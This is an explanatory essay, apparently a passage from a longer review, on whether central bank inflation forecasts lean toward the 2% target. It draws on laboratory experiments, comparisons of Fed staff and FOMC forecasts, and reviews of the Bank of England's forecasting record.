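Researchers cannot ask a central bank to publish false forecasts and watch what happens, so some have tried it with students. The main experiment in *Central bank reputation, cheap talk and transparency as substitutes for commitment* (Duffy and Heinemann, 2021) had 480 participants in Berlin and Pittsburgh. Each group of five had one central banker and four forecasters. The instructions described two containers of water, with the banker moving water from one to the other, and did not mention inflation or unemployment.

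The forecasters earned more the closer their forecasts came to the final level of the second container, which stood for inflation. The banker earned most when inflation was 40 and unemployment, shown by the level of the first container, was 120. Unemployment averaged 140 unless inflation surprised people, so bankers gained in the short run by delivering more inflation than they expected. Each game had a five-in-six chance of continuing after every round, which gave bankers some reason to protect their reputation.

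In one version, the banker first sent the forecasters a nonbinding message stating how much water he or she intended to move. Each extra unit in the message raised their forecasts by about 0.4 units. Forecasters also underpredicted inflation by more than in any other version, as one would expect if the messages understated how much water bankers went on to move. Average unemployment was 129, well below its natural level. In another version, forecasters learned after each round how much water the banker had actually moved, and they gave the messages half as much weight.

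The messages did little to lower inflation, which averaged 69 with them and 75 without them, and 78 when forecasters could check the messages afterwards. It averaged 45 when bankers had to move first and so could not go back on their word. Bankers who sent messages earned about as much as those who had to move first, but this advantage faded as players gained experience. The deception in this experiment only understated inflation, because surprise inflation raised the bankers' earnings. The bankers were also misreporting their own plans, which they knew, whereas a real forecaster has to estimate the future.

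Ahrens, Lustenhouwer and Tettamanzi (2022), in *The Stabilizing Effects of Publishing Strategic Central Bank Projections*, designed an experiment closer to the complaint about targets. They divided 168 participants in Berlin into 24 simulated economies of seven people. After everyone had forecast inflation for eight rounds, the best forecaster in each economy became the central bank's forecaster. The other six kept forecasting, and the median of their forecasts helped determine actual inflation.

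In an experiment by Ahrens and colleagues, the central bank's forecaster saw two numbers before publishing a projection. One was a computer's honest forecast, and the other was the level of expectations that would bring inflation straight to target. Ahrens and colleagues called a projection strategic if it lay between the two. The forecaster also saw an index of how closely the other participants had followed recent projections. At the end, the computer randomly paid the forecaster either for keeping inflation near target or for keeping the index high, so the forecaster had to balance both goals.

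In the experiment, participants who played central banker mostly published strategic projections, and the projections had a statistically significant effect on a forecaster's own numbers in 69% of cases. In other experimental economies, a computer program published the projections. When inflation was within half a point of the target, the program announced the target. When inflation was more than half a point above target, its projection differed from the honest forecast, and the difference was larger if its recent projections had been more credible. When inflation was too low and falling, it announced the midpoint between the target and the last inflation figure.

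Both kinds of strategic projection cut the average squared gap between inflation and target by about two-thirds compared with economies that had no projections. With them, inflation got close to target in about five rounds, a third of the time it took without projections. Projections that the computer drew at random had no significant effect on stability. Ahrens and colleagues then put all the economies through a deep recession that pushed interest rates to zero. Three of the six economies without projections fell into a deflationary spiral, as did two of the eighteen with strategic ones.

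This is good evidence that shading can work when the public follows the forecast. It does not show that shading works better than honesty, because none of the economies received an honest projection. Ahrens and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Mokhtarzadeh and Petersen in which unbiased projections also stabilised the economy, so the gain may come largely from giving people a common number to follow. The experiment also paid participants for steering inflation, so their behaviour is weak evidence about how officials behave.

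### Leaks and lost credibility

As the first section described, Goodhart and Pradhan reply that hundreds of experts could not have kept such a deception secret, and that Goodhart saw none as an insider. Their argument is strongest against the idea that a bank keeps two forecasts, a true one for internal use and a more reassuring one for the public. Many people would have to know about both, and any of them could talk. The Fed also publishes its staff's forecasts after five years.

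The argument that a leak would expose a dishonest forecast is weaker where only one forecast exists. If a committee debates a judgement and settles on the figure that brings inflation back to 2%, the staff have no hidden number to leak. They could only report that the committee had made a judgement, which everyone already knows. Goodhart's experience is relevant evidence, since he sat on the committee that was responsible for the forecast. But Goodhart and Pradhan note that he was not a forecaster at the time, and he rules out only conscious deception, so wishful judgements remain possible.

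The other reply is that bad forecasts harm the central bank that publishes them. Granziera and colleagues, citing McMahon and Rholes (2023), warn that repeated and systematic errors can damage a central bank's credibility and weaken its hold on the public's expectations. The laboratory results fit this, since forecasters who could check the banker's messages gave them half as much weight. A bank that loses its credibility by shading its forecasts also loses the ability to steer expectations with them.

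How much the risk to its reputation deters a bank depends on how quickly the public would notice. Suppose a bank always publishes a two-year forecast half a point too low, and unforeseeable shocks typically push inflation a point up or down. An observer would need about 16 independent errors to be reasonably sure of the bias. Because one shock can affect two years of forecasts, collecting them would take around 32 years. If the bank instead moved its forecasts towards the target from both above and below, the errors could cancel out and the observer might never notice. The risk to its reputation probably prevents large or persistent lies, but it is a poor safeguard against small ones.

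Neither reply works well against a bias that forecasters don't notice in themselves. A team's model might show inflation at 2.6% in two years. A forecast that far from target means an awkward conversation with the committee, so the team checks its assumptions carefully and finds a few that it can reasonably lower. If the model had shown 2.0%, nobody would have checked. Every adjustment is defensible, but the forecasts end up too close to target. Everyone believes the final number, so there is no secret to leak. The bank still loses credibility when its forecasts fail, but it will not see its adjustments as the cause and may blame shocks instead.

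The strategic models do not fit this team either, because in them the bank knows its best estimate and chooses to publish something else. This team's own best estimate has changed. Comparing confidential with published forecasts would not reveal the problem if people under the same pressure produced both.

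## Staff and policymakers' forecasts at the Federal Reserve

Federal Reserve staff prepare confidential forecasts for the policymakers, who set interest rates and have to defend their own forecast before Congress. If policy preferences or publicity distort forecasts, they should distort the policymakers' forecast more than the staff's.

The policymakers also have more information than the staff. The staff finish their forecast about a week before the meeting, and every official can read it before submitting one. Officials could copy it, but they have an extra week of news and know better than the staff what they want to do with interest rates. An objective committee forecast should therefore be at least as accurate as the staff's.

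In July 1979, Fed officials began submitting forecasts every February and July for the Fed's reports to Congress. The public saw only the range and the "central tendency", which leaves out the extremes. Today, according to *Forecasting FOMC Forecasts*, the Fed publishes a summary straight after the meeting, the individual forecasts without names after about five years, and the names after about ten. Officials' forecasts aren't perfectly comparable with the staff's, because the two groups can assume different interest rates.

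### What Romer and Romer found

Christina and David Romer (2008) compared the two sets of forecasts from 1979 to 2001. They extended the standard regression so that both forecasts competed to explain the outcome:

outcome = a + b × staff forecast + c × committee forecast + e

If the policymakers know something the staff don't, the weight on their forecast, c, should be clearly above zero. The Romers found that c was close to 0 and the weight on the staff's forecast, b, was close to 1 for both inflation and unemployment, so someone who had both forecasts would have done best to ignore the committee's.

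Ricardo Nunes, then an economist at the Fed's Board, repeated the exercise on updated data in *Do central banks' forecasts take into account public opinion and views?* (2013). For inflation, he estimated a weight of 1.05 on the staff forecast and −0.07 on the committee's. The average squared error was 0.76 for the staff and 0.93 for the committee, or typical misses of about 0.87 and 0.97 percentage points. The committee forecast economic growth slightly better than the staff did.

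A tenth of a point is a small gap. The weights are also less certain than they look, because the two forecasts usually move together, which makes their separate effects hard to estimate. The standard error on the committee's weight for inflation was 0.40, so a true weight of one half would not be very surprising. Christina Romer described the research to the Minneapolis Fed as a "first pass" with limited data.

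The Romers' more damaging claim was that the committee acted on its inferior forecasts. In earlier work they had estimated how the Fed's interest rate normally responded to the staff forecast, and treated any deviation from that response as a policy surprise. Rates tended to be surprisingly high when the committee expected more inflation than the staff did. In July 1979 and February 1982, for example, the committee's inflation forecast was well above the staff's, and policy was surprisingly tight. In February 1991 it was well below, and policy was surprisingly loose. The Romers suggested that policymakers should take the staff's forecasts as given and only choose among policies.

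Nunes notes that the statistical link between the forecast gap and the surprises was insignificant and explained very little. Even a strong link could arise either because officials who expect more inflation want higher rates or because officials who want higher rates have a reason to forecast more inflation.

The committee's errors were also not in the direction that the complaint about targets would suggest. In the part of Nunes's data that runs to 1999, inflation averaged 3.9%, while the staff's forecasts averaged 4.2% and the committee's 4.3%. If officials had been bending their forecasts towards a lower figure they wanted to reach, their average would have been lower than the staff's.

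### A forecast of the worst case

Ellison and Sargent (2009) argue in *A defence of the FOMC* (journal version 2012) that the Romers misunderstood what the committee was forecasting. They propose that the staff's forecast is a best estimate and the policymakers' forecast is a worst case. In their account, the policymakers respect the staff's model but suspect that it is wrong in ways they can't identify. They plan for the worst case because they want a policy that will turn out tolerably even if the model is wrong.

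Their method comes from robust control, a branch of mathematics in which the policymaker imagines an opponent who tampers with the model to do as much harm as possible. The method penalizes the opponent for straying from the model, because otherwise the worst case would have no limit.

A stripped-down example, with policy held fixed, shows the effect. Suppose the target is 2%, the staff forecast 3%, and the harm is the squared gap between inflation and target. The opponent adds an error w to inflation, choosing it to maximise:

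(1 + w)² − θ × w²

Here θ measures the committee's confidence in the staff's model. The opponent's best choice is w = 1/(θ − 1). If θ is 5, w is 0.25 and the committee publishes 3.25%. If the staff had forecast 1%, the opponent would push the forecast down and the committee would publish 0.75%. When θ falls to 1, the opponent can do unlimited damage and no policy looks acceptable. Specialists call this "neurotic breakdown".

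Forecasts of this kind move away from the target, the opposite of what critics of inflation targeting describe. They would also do poorly in the Romers' test. Ellison and Sargent simulated 68 periods of a small model economy and ran the Romers' regression on the results. The staff forecast got a weight of 1.22 and the committee forecast got −0.16. The committee's squared errors were about a quarter larger than the staff's. Interest rates were also surprisingly high when the committee forecast more inflation than the staff, because policymakers in the model respond to the worst case.

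These simulations show that the theory is consistent with the evidence, but the match was largely built in, because the simulated committee has no information that the staff lack. The average gaps between the two sets of forecasts are a harder test. The Romers found that the committee's inflation forecast was 0.13 of a percentage point above the staff's, which fits a worst-case forecast, but that its unemployment forecast was 0.06 of a point lower, which looks optimistic. Ellison and Sargent reply that very low unemployment combined with high inflation is a sign of bigger swings to come. They can reproduce both gaps if the committee trusts the staff's account of how the economy moves but doubts their reading of its current state. However, they could adjust two measures of doubt to match two numbers, so the fit is not strong support for the theory.

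There is also little sign that officials thought they were describing a worst case, and Ellison and Sargent concede that it is debatable whether people inside the Fed see their work this way. They quote Vincent Reinhart, a former senior Fed official, who said of the committee's members that "they can be bad forecasters and good policymakers" if their differing views inform the decision. That is a fair defence of the policy but a weaker one of the forecasts, which readers outside the Fed would have taken for best estimates.

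### The weight of outside opinion

Nunes looked for an explanation in what everyone else was forecasting. The White House publishes its own economic assumptions with the budget, and a long-running survey collects the forecasts of private economists. He asked whether the committee departed from the staff in the direction of these outside forecasts:

committee − staff = a + b × (outside − staff)

For inflation, the committee's weight on the outside forecast, b, was about 0.25, whether that forecast came from the White House or the private survey. If the staff expected 3% and the White House 4%, the committee would on average have moved its forecast about a quarter of a point towards the White House's. For unemployment, b was around 0.4. The weight that would have made the inflation forecasts most accurate was about zero for the White House and slightly negative for the private survey. These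 best weights have standard errors of about 0.18, so Nunes's conclusion that the committee gave outside forecasts too much weight is more likely right than wrong, but it isn't certain.

He chose a private survey from the previous quarter so that its respondents could not have seen the committee's figures. Until 2000, the Fed's reports or the hearings on them regularly compared the committee's forecast with the White House's, so officials knew how the two differed.

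Nunes also tested whether the forecasts varied with political pressure, using an index that Thomas Havrilesky had built from *Wall Street Journal* articles. The index adds one for each signal that the administration wanted easier money and subtracts one for each signal that it wanted tighter money. Nunes extended it to 2006 and found that each extra signal for easier money was associated with a committee inflation forecast about 0.03 of a point lower relative to the staff's. This is the most uncomfortable of his results, because an administration that wants lower interest rates would welcome a lower inflation forecast.

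Nunes doesn't claim that outside opinion moved the committee's forecasts. Officials may have agreed with the White House for their own reasons. They may also have been pooling information, which usually improves forecasts, or avoiding the embarrassment of standing apart. His findings do fit poorly with the worst-case theory, because the committee departed from the staff's forecasts in much the same way as private forecasters, who set no interest rates and have no reason to publish worst cases.

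If the committee still gives weight to outside forecasts, an inflation target could influence its own forecast indirectly. Outside forecasters who trust the Fed will predict inflation close to 2% two years ahead. If they predict 2%, the staff expect 1.6%, and the committee gives the outside forecast a weight of a quarter, it will publish 1.7%. That forecast would be nearer the target than the Fed's own best evidence supports, even if nobody deliberately biased it.

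### Kinder verdicts on the committee

Later studies have been more favorable to the policymakers. Binder and Wetzel (2018), in *The FOMC versus the staff, revisited*, confirm that officials' additions made the staff's forecasts worse in the period the Romers studied, but find that the additions improved the forecasts in more recent years. The improvement was greater when economic conditions were bad or uncertain. This makes sense if the staff's models work well in ordinary times but miss things in a crisis that experienced people notice, though a few episodes are weak evidence.

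Binder and Sekkel also place Thomas Hogan's work, including his paper *The calculus of dissent*, among the more favourable studies. In a shorter account for AIER, an American economic research institute, Hogan contrasts the good reputation of the staff's forecasts before 2007 with much weaker results in research that includes the Great Recession. Part of the committee's recovery may therefore be due to the staff forecasting less well.

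Brookings' *The Fed staff forecast vs. the median FOMC forecast* extends the comparison to 2017, the last year for which staff forecasts were public when it appeared. It compares 142 pairs of forecasts from 2007 onwards, matching the median of the officials' quarterly projections with the staff's figures. The two were almost equally accurate. Their inflation forecasts differed on average by 0.24 percentage points one year ahead and 0.27 two years ahead.

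The forecast errors of Fed policymakers and staff were highly correlated, so the two groups tended to miss in similar ways. Comparing their forecasts cannot reveal a mistake that both groups make, such as overestimating the Fed's power over inflation.

The only other such comparison among the four central banks that Binder and Sekkel survey is for Canada. The Bank of Canada also releases its staff forecasts after five years, and Champagne and colleagues (2020) found that its Governing Council, which sets interest rates, forecast inflation more accurately than the staff, but not growth. The Council ought to do better, because it publishes its forecast some weeks after the staff present theirs and receives business and consumer surveys and newer data in the meantime.

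The Bank of Canada has had an explicit inflation target since 1991, so the Canadian result suggests that a target need not make policymakers worse forecasters than their staff. However, if inflation kept returning to 2%, a Council that leaned towards 2% out of habit would also have looked accurate. The ranking alone can't show whether the Council's accuracy came from extra information or from the target.

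### What individual officials wanted

The committee's median forecast hides large differences among officials. In February 1994, for example, their inflation forecasts ranged from 2.25% to 4%. In 2010, David Romer published a collection of individual forecasts that let researchers study whether these differences follow the policy each official preferred.

Federal Reserve officials' forecasts are correlated with their policy preferences. *Appropriate Monetary Policy and Forecast Disagreement at the FOMC* (Schultefrankenfeld, 2017) found that officials who voted for a higher interest rate than the majority also forecast higher inflation and lower unemployment. *Forecast dispersion, dissenting votes, and monetary policy preferences of FOMC members* (Eichler and Lähner, 2014) found that between 1992 and 2001, officials with higher inflation forecasts were more likely to dissent in favour of tighter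 policy. Formal dissent is rare, so Tsang and Yang (2023) trained a language-processing model on meeting transcripts from 1976 to 2018 to measure reservations that officials did not express in their votes. These reservations were strongly correlated with officials' published projections.

Officials who wanted tighter policy projected higher inflation. This is not suspicious in itself, since anyone who expects high inflation should want higher rates. It is a little odd, however, because officials base their projections on their own preferred rates, and an official who assumes higher rates than colleagues do should, other things equal, project lower inflation. The officials who wanted tighter policy must therefore have seen much stronger price pressures or exaggerated.

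Voting rights help separate these explanations. The Fed's governors and the president of the New York Fed always vote, while the other eleven regional presidents share four votes in rotation. Having a vote should not change how much inflation a president expects. Yet *Strategic forecasting on the FOMC* (Tillmann, 2011) found systematic differences between the forecasts of voters and non-voters. Non-voters who favoured tighter policy forecast more inflation than the consensus, and those who favoured looser policy forecast less. Tillmann concluded that non-voters were using their forecasts to influence the discussion.

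Rülke and Tillmann (2010), in *Do FOMC Members Herd?*, compared officials' forecasts with actual inflation to test whether officials exaggerated their differences from the consensus. An honest forecast is as likely to be too high as too low, whether or not it is above the consensus. If officials exaggerate, their above-consensus forecasts will be too high more than half the time, and their below-consensus forecasts too low more than half the time. The test averages these two frequencies. A score of 0.5 means no distortion, a lower score means officials keep their forecasts close to the consensus, and a higher score means they deliberately move away from it.

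Inflation forecasts made between 1992 and 1998 scored 0.61 one quarter ahead and 0.65 three and five quarters ahead. Growth forecasts scored 0.53, which is indistinguishable from the 0.5 expected of honest forecasts. Non-voters' inflation forecasts scored 0.64 and voters' scored 0.57, and only the non-voters' score was clearly above 0.5.

The evidence that officials forecast strategically is suggestive but has some weak points. The gap between voters and non-voters is only a little larger than its standard error. The sample covers seven years, so the more than one hundred forecasts at each horizon are tested against only a handful of inflation outcomes. An official who was overconfident in his or her own judgement, but not trying to sway anyone, would also get a high score.

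If the exaggeration was deliberate, it was probably aimed at other policymakers. Outsiders could not find out who had made each forecast until about ten years later. Policymakers who wanted tighter policy and those who wanted looser policy also exaggerated in opposite directions, and the central tendency leaves out the extremes, so most of the effect would have disappeared before the public saw the forecasts. This shows that officials may use forecasts to argue for a policy, but that is very different from a central bank misleading the country about inflation.

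Officials' forecasts also reflect personal influences other than their preferences. Binder and Sekkel cite studies that trace differences between the forecasts to economic conditions in officials' districts and to the inflation they have lived through. Regional presidents' forecasts reflect local conditions more as their reappointment approaches.

### Does the gap follow the target?

Most of this evidence predates January 2012, when the Fed announced its 2% goal. The Romers' sample ends in 2001, the individual forecasts in Tillmann's studies come from the 1990s, and Nunes's main inflation results stop in 1999. These studies are good evidence that preferences and outside opinion can affect a policymaker's forecast, but they can't show that an inflation target causes this. If anything, they show that forecasts can be distorted without a target.

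In the Brookings data, which extend past the announcement, the officials' median forecast for headline inflation was above the staff's in 75% of the 142 pairs and below it in only two. Inflation was mostly under 2% in those years, so a higher forecast was usually closer to the target. In December 2015, for instance, the staff expected 1.2% for the following year and officials expected 1.6%. Taken alone, this looks like a pull towards 2% in the officials' forecasts.

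A pull should reverse when inflation is high, however, and what little evidence there is suggests that it doesn't. Minutes of the June 2023 meeting disclosed the staff forecast early, and officials were again the higher of the two:

| Inflation forecast | Staff | Officials | Nearer to 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, 1979–1999 | 4.2% | 4.3% | Staff |
| For 2016, made in December 2015 | 1.2% | 1.6% | Officials |
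| For 2023, made in June 2023 | 3.0% | 3.2% | Staff |

Officials seem to forecast somewhat more inflation than the staff whatever the conditions. Either a lasting preference for erring on the high side or a habit of assuming looser policy than the staff do could explain this. The 2015 forecast was also the more accurate one, since inflation came in at 1.7%. Brookings pools the years before and after 2012, and a single meeting in 2023 isn't enough evidence to settle the question.

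Other recent work is harder to interpret without the staff's forecasts. *Optimal forward guidance in monetary policy* reports systematic gaps between officials' projections and private forecasts, and treats them as consistent with a model in which the most useful projections mislead the public. The gaps could also arise because officials and private forecasters make different assumptions about interest rates.

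The San Francisco Fed's *Examining the Performance of FOMC Inflation Forecasts* (2024) found that officials kept lowering their forecasts before the pandemic, when inflation was mostly below 2%, and kept raising them from 2021, when it surged. In both periods, the size of their past revisions helped to predict their next errors, so they were adjusting too slowly. Officials could have been keeping their forecasts too close to the 2% target, or they could have been honest but slow to recognize that the economy had changed. If the staff's forecasts adjusted just as slowly, the officials' preferences are unlikely to be the cause, but the staff forecasts from 2022, when inflation was furthest above the target, are still confidential.

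## Honest overconfidence that inflation will return to target

Fed officials who revise their forecasts too slowly may sincerely expect inflation to return to 2% sooner than it does. In that case, they are overconfident rather than shading their forecasts. Goodhart and Pradhan dismiss deliberate deception as an explanation and think overconfidence accounts for much of the error in official forecasts in calm years.

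### How a sincere forecast ends up near the target

Many central bank models contain some version of the rule in the misreporting model described earlier, in which inflation equals expected inflation plus the output gap and any cost shock. Forecasters therefore have to make an assumption about how much inflation firms and workers will expect, and they usually assume that these expectations are anchored at the target.

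Suppose an energy shock takes inflation to 6% and then ends, with spending at its normal level. If everyone still expects 2%, inflation returns to 2% the next year without any rise in interest rates. If people instead expect the average of 2% and last year's inflation, it will be 4% the next year and 3% the year after. A forecaster who wrongly assumes that everyone still expects 2% will publish 2% for the second year, which is one point too low. If inflation instead falls to 0%, the same forecaster will again publish 2% for the second year, which is too high because inflation will be 1.5%.

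A bank that overestimates the effect of interest rates will also be too confident that inflation will return to target. Suppose inflation is heading for 4% and the bank raises its rate by two points, believing that each point lowers inflation by one point. It will forecast 2%, but if each point lowers inflation by only half a point, inflation will be 3%. It is hard to tell from forecast errors alone whether a bank made this mistake or relied too much on the public's expectations. A bank that makes both mistakes will raise rates too little, because it thinks expectations will also help lower inflation.

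Judgement can push forecasts further towards the target. Forecasters always adjust what their models produce, and they are less likely to question a familiar number. The team described earlier, for example, would not have checked a result of 2.0%.

### Forecast errors in calm years and in crises

Goodhart and Pradhan compared two-year forecasts from the Bank of England, the ECB and the Fed with actual inflation, and split the record into calm periods and crises. In their regressions without an intercept, a slope above 1 means inflation was mostly higher than forecast, and a slope below 1 means it was mostly lower.

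| Forecasts made | Bank of England | ECB | Federal Reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the start of targeting to autumn 2008 | 1.04 | 1.30 | 1.22 |
| Late 2008 to 2010 | 1.61 | 1.38 | 1.11 |
| 2011 to 2019 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.91 |

Over longer samples that combine these periods, the slopes are 1.06 for the Bank of England, 1.08 for the ECB and 1.00 for the Fed. They are close to 1 because errors in opposite directions cancelled out, not because the forecasts were excellent.

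The ECB is the clearest case of a central bank repeatedly expecting inflation to return to the level it wanted. Before the financial crisis, inflation ran slightly above 2%, and the ECB kept forecasting that it would fall to about 1.7%, which it never did. After 2010, the average forecast was about 1.6%, while inflation averaged just under 1%. All twenty quarterly forecasts made from June 2011 to March 2016 were too high.

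The slopes for 2011 to 2019 are less certain than their standard errors of about 0.1 suggest. Those standard errors appear to treat each quarter's error as independent, but the errors came in long streaks. A rough correction makes the standard errors three to five times as large, so none of the three slopes is clearly different from 1. The oil price collapse that began in 2014 lowered inflation in all three economies, so the three banks don't provide independent tests either.

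During the financial crisis, the central banks were too pessimistic. Early in 2009, the Bank of England forecast that inflation would be 0.5% two years later, but it was 3.6%. The Bank's five forecasts from late 2008 to late 2009 were too low by 1.9 to 3.1 percentage points. The ECB's forecast of 1% for early 2011 was also too low. Goodhart and Pradhan think the forecasters underestimated both the stimulus and the economy's capacity to recover.

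This episode is evidence against the view that the target always determines the forecast. The Bank of England's forecast was 1.5 points below its target, and a forecast of 2% would have been more accurate. Goodhart and Pradhan give the Bank some credit for seriously trying to forecast instead of relying on models in which inflation returns to target almost automatically. The forecast assumed that interest rates would follow market expectations. A forecast so far below target was an argument for looser policy, so later stimulus may explain some of the error.

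When Covid struck in 2020, the three banks left their two-year forecasts almost unchanged. The Bank of England forecast 2.0% for early 2022, when inflation was 5.5%. The ECB forecast 1.5%, and inflation was 6.1%. Nobody could have predicted the vaccines' success or the war in Ukraine, but Goodhart and Pradhan point out that much of the rise in inflation came before the war. They add that for most of the preceding decade the Bank of England had published the same range of uncertainty around its two-year forecast and treated the risks as evenly balanced. They write that by then the two-year forecast was "not so much a forecast any longer, but rather an assumption".

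### Whether faith in anchored expectations is to blame

Goodhart and Pradhan reach their explanation partly by elimination. They doubt that economists misjudged the direct effect of interest rates on spending, so the remaining explanation is a belief that the public's expectations will bring inflation back to target if the central bank is credible. Investors and professional forecasters listen to central banks, but firms and households set prices and wages. The surveys Goodhart and Pradhan review suggest that households judge inflation largely by the prices they see while shopping, especially for food, and that managers do much the same.

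They also tested data on Americans' expectations. In a University of Michigan survey, the inflation that households expected over the next year was more closely related to current inflation (a coefficient of 0.39) than to inflation a year later (0.20). Expectations for the next five years followed average inflation over the previous five, and had no stable relationship with actual inflation over the next five. They conclude that expectations may be near the target because inflation has stayed near it, rather than the other way round.

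If central banks relied too heavily on anchored expectations, the mistake was an easy one to make. Expectations hardly moved during two decades of low inflation, so forecasters could not tell from the data whether people trusted the central bank or had simply got used to low inflation. The difference mattered only once inflation rose. The Economics Observatory's *Why did the Bank of England need a review of its forecasting* similarly suggests that the Bank initially thought the inflation spike was temporary because it had too much faith in anchored expectations.

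The evidence for this explanation is suggestive but not conclusive. Goodhart and Pradhan guess that forecasts in calm years would have been more accurate with no weight on helpful expectations, but they couldn't check this without the banks' internal data. Their test used American data, while the calm-period slopes furthest from 1 were the ECB's. They also offer a rival explanation: forecasters missed a long-running downward pressure on prices, such as the growth of the global labour supply. Between 2011 and 2019, inflation below forecast in Britain and the euro area tended to coincide with growth above forecast, a pattern that cheaper supply would produce but weak demand would not. Forecasters who missed such a trend would have overpredicted inflation even if they had been right about expectations.

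### Models and judgement at the Bank of England

Ben Bernanke had access to the kind of internal evidence that Goodhart and Pradhan lacked. For *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (2024), he and his team conducted about 60 interviews, and he spent three weeks at the Bank before its November 2023 decision. He found that the Bank's main model, COMPASS, assumes that long-run inflation expectations are fixed at 2%. This builds a presumption that inflation will return to target into its simulations, and he reports that the model tends to bring the economy back to normal too quickly.

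This confirms that at least one bank built anchored expectations into its main model, but COMPASS was not solely responsible for the problems in the published forecasts. By the time of the review, its influence had shrunk so much that staff no longer used it to predict the effects of interest-rate changes. They relied more on specialised models, purely statistical models, and judgement.

Staff adjusted the models' results when they drafted the forecast, and MPC members then added their own adjustments. Each quarter's forecast started from the previous one, and new adjustments were usually added to the old ones. Bernanke concluded that this practice could "paper over problems with the models" and make forecasters slower to notice that the economy had changed. If a model keeps predicting too little inflation and the committee keeps raising the forecast by hand, the published forecast may look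 reasonable, and nobody has to ask why the model is wrong.

He did not show that judgement pulled the forecasts towards 2%, and in one of his examples it did the opposite. Committee members had come to believe that high inflation was feeding into wages more strongly and for longer than the models allowed, so they raised the forecasts for inflation and wages. This corrected a model in which inflation returned to target too fast.

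For the Bank of England's forecast evaluation of January 2026, staff ran COMPASS without judgemental adjustments on the data available at each date from 2015 to 2025. The model's typical inflation error was about three times that of the published forecast for the current quarter, but about 10% smaller two and three years ahead. However, staff used a 2025 version of the model, whose better treatment of energy drew on the recent crisis, so the unadjusted model had some benefit of hindsight. Judgement therefore seems to add a lot when forecasters have fresh news to interpret, and little or nothing two years ahead.

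### The Bank of England's record since 1997

In *Forecast accuracy and efficiency at the Bank of England*, Kanngiesser and Willems (2024), two economists at the Bank, collected the MPC's quarterly forecasts since 1997 for inflation, real wage growth, economic growth and unemployment, up to three years ahead. Their main results cover the period since November 2011, when the Bank introduced its current forecasting system.

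The median error for inflation was close to zero at every horizon, but a few very large misses after 2020 made the average forecast too low. The errors grew with the horizon for about six quarters and then levelled off. The Bank's forecasts were more accurate than those from two simple methods, one that assumes inflation will stay where it is (a random walk) and one that extrapolates from inflation's past behaviour (an autoregression). Two years ahead, the typical error was 2.3 times the Bank's for the random walk and 1.4 times for the autoregression.

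Coroneo compared the same forecasts with similar benchmarks for 2014 to 2023 and split the decade in half. Her average errors for two-year forecasts, in percentage points, show how much the typical result depends on the period:

| Average error, two years ahead | 2014–2018 | 2019–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of England | −0.53 | 2.21 |
| Autoregression | −0.67 | 2.08 |
| Random walk | −0.22 | 2.44 |

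The Bank forecast too much inflation when inflation was low and too little when it was high, as one would expect if its forecasts leaned towards 2%. Coroneo also observes that the Bank's longer-range forecasts stayed closer to the target than the benchmarks did. But the benchmarks' errors changed sign too, and neither benchmark uses a target. Most of the change in the Bank's errors must therefore have come from shocks that none of these methods could foresee.

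She concludes that the Bank's forecasts were still accurate relative to the benchmarks, though their advantage was clearest when inflation was stable. In the first half of the decade, the Bank's two-year forecasts missed by 0.92 points on average, against 1.34 for the autoregression. In the second half, both missed by just over 3 points. Each half contains only twenty forecasts, and their two-year errors overlap heavily.

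These comparisons leave out the most relevant benchmark, a constant forecast equal to the target. The appendix to Goodhart and Pradhan lists the Bank's two-year forecasts made from 2011 to 2019 alongside the outcomes. By those figures, the Bank missed by an average of 0.78 percentage points, and a constant forecast of 2% would have missed by 0.75. The Bank's departures from 2% therefore did not make its forecasts more accurate. This would be expected if the Bank had already used its information to set policy, but also if its small departures from target were arbitrary.

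The Bank of England has since extended the record with forecasts made up to August 2025. Inflation was on average 0.1 percentage points above the Bank's two-year forecasts in 2015–2019 and 3.9 points above them in 2022–2025. Wage growth was 0.8 points below forecast in the earlier period and 3.1 points above in the later one. Outside forecasters and statistical models did no better at forecasting inflation two years ahead.

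The energy shock and other global pressures can account for most of the peak error in 2022, but they explain the later errors less well. One-year forecasts became more accurate as inflation fell, while two- and three-year forecasts remained too low. Staff think that high inflation fed into wages and then back into prices, and that firms and workers may have changed how they set prices and pay. Although the forecasts passed most of the Bank's tests of whether it had used past information well, the three-year forecasts failed a test of whether a simple rescaling would have improved them.

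### Did the Bank overrate interest rates?

A forecast can also be wrong about how one part of the economy affects another. Kanngiesser and Willems looked for such mistakes by asking whether one forecast predicted the errors in another:

inflation error = a + b × forecast of wage growth

If b is positive, inflation tended to exceed the forecast when the Bank expected strong wage growth, so the Bank had underestimated how much wages push up prices. This pattern appears in the two- and three-year-ahead forecasts made since 2011. It is consistent with overconfidence, since a model that understates the effect of wages will predict that inflation returns to target too soon. The evidence for the pattern is not clear in the full sample since 1997.

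They repeated the exercise with the interest rates on three-year government bonds. If the Bank had overrated its power over inflation, inflation should have been higher than forecast when those rates were high. Instead, it was lower than forecast at every horizon they examined, which suggests that the Bank had underrated the effect of interest rates. Unemployment three years ahead also rose less than forecast. They suggest that higher rates may have worked partly by lowering the public's inflation expectations, and that the forecasts gave this channel too little weight.

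This could be true even if Goodhart and Pradhan are right that central banks relied too much on expectations, because a model that fixes long-run expectations at 2% can cause both problems. Expectations can't rise after a shock, so inflation fades too quickly in the model. They also can't fall much when the bank tightens, so the model understates the effect of interest rates.

The result on interest rates could have a less interesting explanation. Bond rates were extremely low in 2020 and 2021, just before the surge in inflation that nobody forecast, and this alone would make low rates appear to predict inflation above forecast. Kanngiesser and Willems give less weight to unusual errors, which reduces the problem but may not remove it. The Bank of England calls these tests indicative because they are sensitive to the choice of period and the treatment of outliers.

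A habit of predicting a return to 2% can't explain the errors in the MPC's forecasts of late 2022 and early 2023. Assuming that interest rates would follow market expectations, the committee projected inflation well below target two years ahead, at 1.4% in the first forecast and 1.0% in the second. Inflation came in above these forecasts, even though the committee mostly went on to set higher rates than markets had expected, which should have pushed inflation below them.

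### Sincere forecasts that still depend on the target

If overconfidence explains the misses, officials were not being dishonest. Outside forecasters have little reason to protect the Bank's reputation, yet their errors were about as large as the Bank's, which suggests that most of the profession shared the same beliefs. Evidence also supported those beliefs. British inflation averaged almost exactly 2% between 1999 and 2022, so someone who studied the data without ever having heard of the target would also have expected inflation to return to about 2%.

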